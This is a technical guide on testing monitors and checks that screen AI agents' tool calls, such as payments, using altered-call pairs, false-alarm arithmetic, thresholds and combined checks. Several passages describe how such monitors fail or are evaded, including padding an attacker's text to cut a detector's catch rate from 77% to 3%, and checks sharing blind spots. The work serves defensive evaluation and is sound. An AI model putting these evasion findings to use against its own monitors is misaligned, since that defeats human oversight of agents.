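Detailed logs contain account numbers and other private data, which is a reason to restrict access and eventually delete them. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks for logs that let authorised people reconstruct an agent's actions, which is possible only if the logs still exist when an investigation starts. Workplace fraud typically lasts a year before anyone finds it, so a company that deletes its payment logs after 90 days would often have nothing left to investigate.

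## Testing how many altered calls a check catches

A developer can test a check on a log of past calls, usually by copying runs that went well, changing a single value in each copy, and counting how many copies the check flags. Real harmful calls are usually too rare to give a useful catch rate, and some of them go unnoticed. When the developer changes a value deliberately, they know which value is wrong and what it should have been.

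### Making the pairs

Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, tested AI monitors this way on agents that work with hospital records. The 416 faulty copies each contained one error, such as the wrong patient, a dose ten times too high or a correct number with the wrong unit. Chen and colleagues altered correct runs in a similar way for TraceSafe-Bench. For payments, the steps would be:

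1. Collect sound runs, and confirm against independent records that they are sound.
2. Copy each run and change one argument in the copy.
3. Update whatever depends on that value. If the agent's closing message still reads "paid €4,180" after a payment of €4,810, a check could spot the contradiction, which wouldn't be there if the agent had misread the invoice.
4. Label the copy by how much harm the new value would do.

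Each run should yield several copies, because a check may catch one kind of change and miss another. The March invoice could give these:

| Change to the sound payment | What supports the new value | Label |
|---|---|---|
| a stranger's account | nothing | severe |
| a stranger's account | a letter about new bank details | severe |
| €41,800 | nothing | severe |
| €4,810 | nothing | moderate |
| €4,810 | the agent's note, "total €4,810" | moderate |
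| the supplier's new account | supplier file, updated after a phone call | sound |
| fields in a different order | the invoice | sound |

The second column matters a lot. In *Judges Follow the Reference*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) hid the source of a correct value from four AI judges and left a wrong value in view. The judges scored the wrong value higher in 60% to 73% of comparisons. When another model first read the full history and wrote down the expected value, the judges preferred the correct value at least 98% of the time.

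Values altered by a simple rule may be easier to catch than real mistakes. Ma and colleagues changed one argument in each of 2,334 correct financial calls, for example by moving a date by one to three years. The same four judges scored correct values above wrong ones 83% to 89% of the time on this set, but only 63% to 79% on a set of mistakes that real models had made. The two sets also used different tasks, so the rule may not explain the whole gap. A company should still include in its test any real mistakes it has found.

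Ghafouri used fixed rules to label each error's harm at one of four levels, from no plausible effect on the patient to permanent harm or death. Only 12 of the 416 errors were at the top level. A check that caught all 12 could still miss up to a quarter of such errors, so a developer should create extra altered calls with the most harmful kinds of error.

### Unusual values that are correct

If all the sound runs are routine, a check that rejects anything unfamiliar will score very well. For *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 19 AI models write programs to check agents' work, then tested the programs on reference solutions, valid variants, ordinary errors and deliberate attacks. Depending on the model, the programs rejected 79% to 96% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones. Most of the wrongful rejections the researchers analysed came from programs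 that rejected every solution to their task.

Default values cause a similar problem. Ma and colleagues set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of correct values. The judges accepted correct defaults that the user hadn't mentioned 14 to 51 percentage points less often than correct values visible in the conversation. The sound half of a payment test should therefore include first payments to new suppliers, goodwill refunds, and defaults such as the currency.

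A test with too many unusual cases can make a check look worse than it is. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) describes a detector that flagged 11.8% of ordinary sound runs and 38.7% of deliberately difficult ones. The difficult runs made up 27% of the sound runs in the test, which gives a false alarm rate of 19%. If they made up 5% of a company's sound runs, the rate would be about 13%. A developer should report the two rates separately and weight them by how common each kind of run is in actual use.

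### Checking the test itself

The altered copies may share some feature besides the alteration itself that lets a check recognize them. One of Abbasi and colleagues' detectors ranked attacked runs above sound ones 99.9% of the time on the benchmark it was trained on, but only 52% of the time on AgentDojo. It had learned how the first benchmark's text was generated. For example, "2026" appeared in 74% of the ordinary sound training runs and 5% of the attacked ones.

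A harmless edit can reveal this problem. In *Agent Safety From Within*, Jiao and Anderson (2026) compared runs that differed only in the description of the tool the agent had called. As a control, they made the same edit to the description of a tool the agent never used. A detector that reacts to both edits is responding to the editing rather than the danger. In a payment test, reordering the fields works as the same kind of control.

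The labels also need checking. Two people reviewed 100 of Ma and colleagues' altered financial values and confirmed that 96 were wrong, but two could also have been correct and two were unclear. Kekatos and colleagues found a mistake in their own software, which looked for approvals by searching tool names for "ack". This also matched "slack", so inviting someone to Slack counted as an approval for everything that followed. Fixing the mistake raised the share of successful attacks flagged in the Slack tasks from 40% to 64%.

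Yin and colleagues recommend trying the test on three useless checks: one that accepts everything, one that rejects everything, and one that accepts only the original solution. If any of them scores well, the test is missing a kind of case. Testing a check only on good input can also hide its faults. The checker in *EnterpriseSynth* (2026) caught only 57% to 80% of deliberate errors at first, and 98% after its developers fixed the gaps those errors revealed. A developer who improves a check this way should measure it again on new errors.

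### Reporting the results

An average catch rate can hide large differences. The general rules that Kekatos and colleagues tested flagged 70% of successful attacks overall, but 97% in banking and 17% in travel. The catch rate should therefore be reported separately for each argument type, and preferably for each harm level.

Pairs also make it possible to count only the flags that the wrong value caused:

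```
gain = (pairs with only the altered copy flagged
        − pairs with only the original flagged) / all pairs
```

Ghafouri's monitors flagged 56% of correct runs when given only the task and the agent's final answer. For errors that left the answer unchanged, their gain was −0.01, so the flags did not help detect those errors. When the monitors were also given the tool calls and responses, the gain rose to 0.81 and the false alarm rate fell to 7%.

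The developer should also run the agent with the check switched on and count the tasks it completes, because recorded runs can't show whether a blocked agent would have found another way or given up. Wang and colleagues found CaMeL's main drawback through this count in their comparison.

Each rate needs an interval, because small tests give imprecise results. For the known-payee rule's six false alarms in 25 sound runs, a standard formula called the Wilson interval gives a range of about 12% to 43%:

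```python
from math import sqrt

def interval(k, n, z=1.96):          # 1.96 gives 95%
    p = k / n
    d = 1 + z*z/n
    mid = (p + z*z/(2*n)) / d
    half = z * sqrt(p*(1 - p)/n + z*z/(4*n*n)) / d
    return mid - half, mid + half

interval(6, 25)                      # 0.115 to 0.434
```

To be 95% confident that a false alarm rate is below 0.1%, a developer needs about 3,000 sound calls without a single false alarm.

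The formula is for independent runs, but ten runs on copies of the same invoice are not independent. To account for this, Ghafouri repeatedly drew random sets of tasks, keeping all runs of each task together, and measured how much the results varied.

When two checks are applied to the same runs, only the runs where their results differ help show which check is better. The known-payee rule and the broader rule differed on only five of the 25 sound banking runs. Even if two checks were equally good, five differences would all favor the same check one time in 16, so a developer needs more than five to be confident that one check is better.

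### How many flags are real

Suppose 10 of an agent's 10,000 calls are harmful, and two checks each catch 70% of them.

| False alarm rate | Harmful calls flagged | Sound calls flagged | Share of flags that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 7 | 2,398 | 0.3% |
| 0.1% | 7 | 10 | 41% |

The first check produces about 2,400 flags, nearly all of them false. The likelihood ratio gives the same result in a form that is easier to compare between checks:

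```
likelihood ratio = catch rate / false alarm rate
odds after a flag = odds before × likelihood ratio

24% false alarms:   70 / 24  = 2.9    1/999 × 2.9 = 0.0029   (0.3%)
0.1% false alarms:  70 / 0.1 = 700    1/999 × 700 = 0.70     (41%)
```

A ratio of 1 means that a flag carries no information. Claude Code's auto mode scored 0.96 in the outside stress test with vague or broad requests. Comparisons are fair only between checks that judged the same calls, like these two pairs:

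| Calls | Check | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo banking runs | flag every unapproved payment | 79.2% | 44.0% | 1.8 |
| AgentDojo banking runs | flag unknown payees | 70.0% | 24.0% | 2.9 |
| Steps from AgentDojo logs | GPT-4o as monitor | 100.0% | 62.2% | 1.6 |
| Steps from AgentDojo logs | TS-Guard | 89.5% | 7.4% | 12.1 |

The ratio is a poor measure of misses. A check that caught only 7% of harmful calls, with a 0.01% false alarm rate, would also score 700. GPT-4o has the lowest ratio in the table, but it missed no harmful calls, so a call it passes is probably safe.

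Published tests rarely include this arithmetic. In the 11 evaluations of agent detectors that Abbasi and colleagues reviewed, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test sets that also contained sound runs, and no evaluation varied that share. One of their detectors ranked an attacked run above a sound one 88% of the time, but if 2% of runs were attacked, it would raise 12 false alarms for every correct one. If 0.1% were attacked, only 0.4% of its alarms would be correct.

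*PreAct-Bench* (2026) sets a base rate of 8% and counts a monitor as informative if it misses at most 25% of the bad cases and at least 70% of its flags are correct. A monitor that only just met the second condition would have a likelihood ratio of about 27. If 10 of 10,000 calls were harmful, fewer than 3% of its flags would be correct.

### Choosing a threshold

Many checks give each call a score, and the developer decides how high the score must be for a flag. A flag is worth reviewing if the loss it is expected to prevent exceeds the cost of the review:

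```
chance the call is harmful × chance the reviewer stops it × loss
    > cost of a review
```

Suppose a review costs €5 and the reviewer stops 60% of the harmful calls they see. Reviewing a €4,180 payment that the company couldn't recover pays off if the call has more than a 0.2% chance of being harmful. For a refund of €845.00 instead of €84.50, which loses €760.50, the chance must be above 1.1%. The check with a 24% false alarm rate would be worth using for the payments but not for the refunds, because 0.3% of the calls it flags are harmful. But if reading thousands of false alarms made the reviewer careless and they stopped only 40% of the harmful payments, the reviews would cost more than they saved.

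The developer can compare thresholds by adding the cost of reviews to the remaining losses for each one. The figures below are invented, again with 10 harmful calls in 10,000.

| Threshold | Harmful calls flagged | Sound calls flagged | Total cost, payments | Total cost, refunds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0 | 0 | €41,800 | €7,605 |
| High | 4 | 10 | €31,838 | €5,850 |
| Medium | 7 | 100 | €24,779 | €4,946 |
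| Low | 9 | 999 | €24,268 | €8,538 |

The low threshold is slightly better than the other options for payments, but for refunds it costs more than having no check, so using one threshold for every tool would be a mistake.

The developer should choose the threshold on one set of runs and test it on another. Abbasi and colleagues set a threshold to catch 80% of attacks in the training data, but one detector caught only 68% in the test data. Thresholds can also fail when the agent's work changes. Another detector had false alarm rates of 12% to 32% in areas it was trained on, such as e-mail and banking. When its training left out an area and all its tools, its false alarm rate in that area rose to between 50% and 72%.

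### Combining two checks

A harmful call gets past two checks only if both miss it. Suppose one misses 30% of harmful calls and the other misses 60%:

```
independent misses:  0.30 × 0.60 = 18%
full overlap:        the smaller rate = 30%
```

If both checks catch exactly the same altered calls, the second adds nothing. If a flag from either check stops a call, false alarms also add up. Two checks with false alarm rates of 2% and 5% would together flag up to 7% of sound calls.

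*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured this overlap on 560 agent actions that a check should have blocked. One check was a set of 174 text-matching rules, and the others were language models acting as judges.

| Pair | Missed by each | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

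A simple way to measure how often two checks miss the same calls is to count how many of the first check's misses the second catches. The judge caught 68 of the 75 calls that the rules missed, while the second judge caught only 30 of the 59 that the first judge missed.

Two checks may share blind spots because they read the same false letter, lack the same record or have learned similar habits. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' errors overlap more if the models are accurate, share a developer or use the same base architecture. Some calls are also hard for every check. Yang estimates that difficulty explains between 32% and 62% of the overlap between judges, depending on how one measures it.

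Large panels of models have the same weakness. If every pair of judges has the same correlation between its errors, a common formula gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

```
effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × correlation)

10 judges, correlation 0.21:  10 / 2.89 = 3.5
 9 judges, correlation 0.39:   9 / 4.12 = 2.2
```

The first panel comes from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) and the second from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026). In the second panel, all nine judges were wrong at the same time on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent judges would be expected to agree on a wrong answer for fewer than one item in the whole set. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find such shared mistakes.

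A check's own accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much it adds to other checks. Yang added rules for cloud services to the existing set, which cut the set's miss rate by a fifth but caught nothing that three judges together had missed. Ghafouri combined two different kinds of check, a rule-based checker with access to the full hospital record and a group of AI judges, which together caught 97% of the errors.

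The developer also has to decide in advance how to count a call that a check sends to a person. One of Yang's judges sent 47 of the 560 actions to a person, and changing whether these counted as catches or misses reversed five of the study's conclusions. If a person makes the final decision, the test should include that person's catch rate.

### What public benchmarks record

Developers can use public benchmarks instead of making their own pairs, but many checks need information that the benchmarks leave out. Kekatos and colleagues examined three collections used in research on agent safety: AgentDojo, STAC (attacks built from several harmless-looking calls) and R-Judge (agent records labelled safe or unsafe). For comparison, they examined τ-bench, which tests agents on customer service for airlines and shops.

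| | AgentDojo | STAC | R-Judge | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs or records | 6,899 | 483 | 571 | 1,980 |
| Approvals found in the tool calls | 0 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Average user messages per run | 1.00 | 2.61 | not reported | 7.08 |
| User gave permission before the harmful call or change | 0% | 0.6% | not reported | 52.5% |
| Timestamps | none | none | none | not reported |

AgentDojo can't test rules about approvals, and better software wouldn't help, because its user sends one message at the start and can't answer proposals. Without timestamps, nobody can test a rule that an approval expires after a day. In τ-bench, the user can reply, and in just over half the runs gives explicit permission before the agent changes anything. But τ-bench has no attacks, so it can't provide a catch rate. Kekatos and colleagues suggest that the most valuable addition would be a benchmark with τ-bench's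 conversations and AgentDojo's attack labels.

Until one exists, a company that wants to test rules about approvals or timing needs to record its own agent runs. Kekatos and colleagues list 12 fields to record for each event, including the time, the recipient, the source of the data, the approval, and the state before and after. The software that runs the agent has all of this information when the agent makes the call.

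### Why the test needs an attacker

The stricter version of the known-payee check trusts only replies to the agent's own lookups. Its results differ from the simpler version's only when an outsider has planted a false record, so adding more runs without such a record won't reveal any difference between them.

The attacks recorded in AgentDojo didn't show a difference between the two versions either. Both flagged the same 403 of 576 successful attacks, because those attacks were designed to fool the agent and not the check.

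A developer should therefore give a tester the check's exact rules and let them write wherever an outsider could, such as in e-mails, invoices and payment references. Small changes may be enough to get past a check. One of Abbasi and colleagues' detectors had learned to treat short tool responses as a sign of attack. Adding 1,200 characters to the attacker's text cut the detector's catch rate from 77% to 3%, though the researchers didn't test whether the longer text would still fool an agent.

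Passing such a test shows only that the check resists the attacks the tester tried. This caution also applies to combined checks. In Yang's study, the rules and the judge missed few of the same actions, but nobody had tried to find actions that would get past both.
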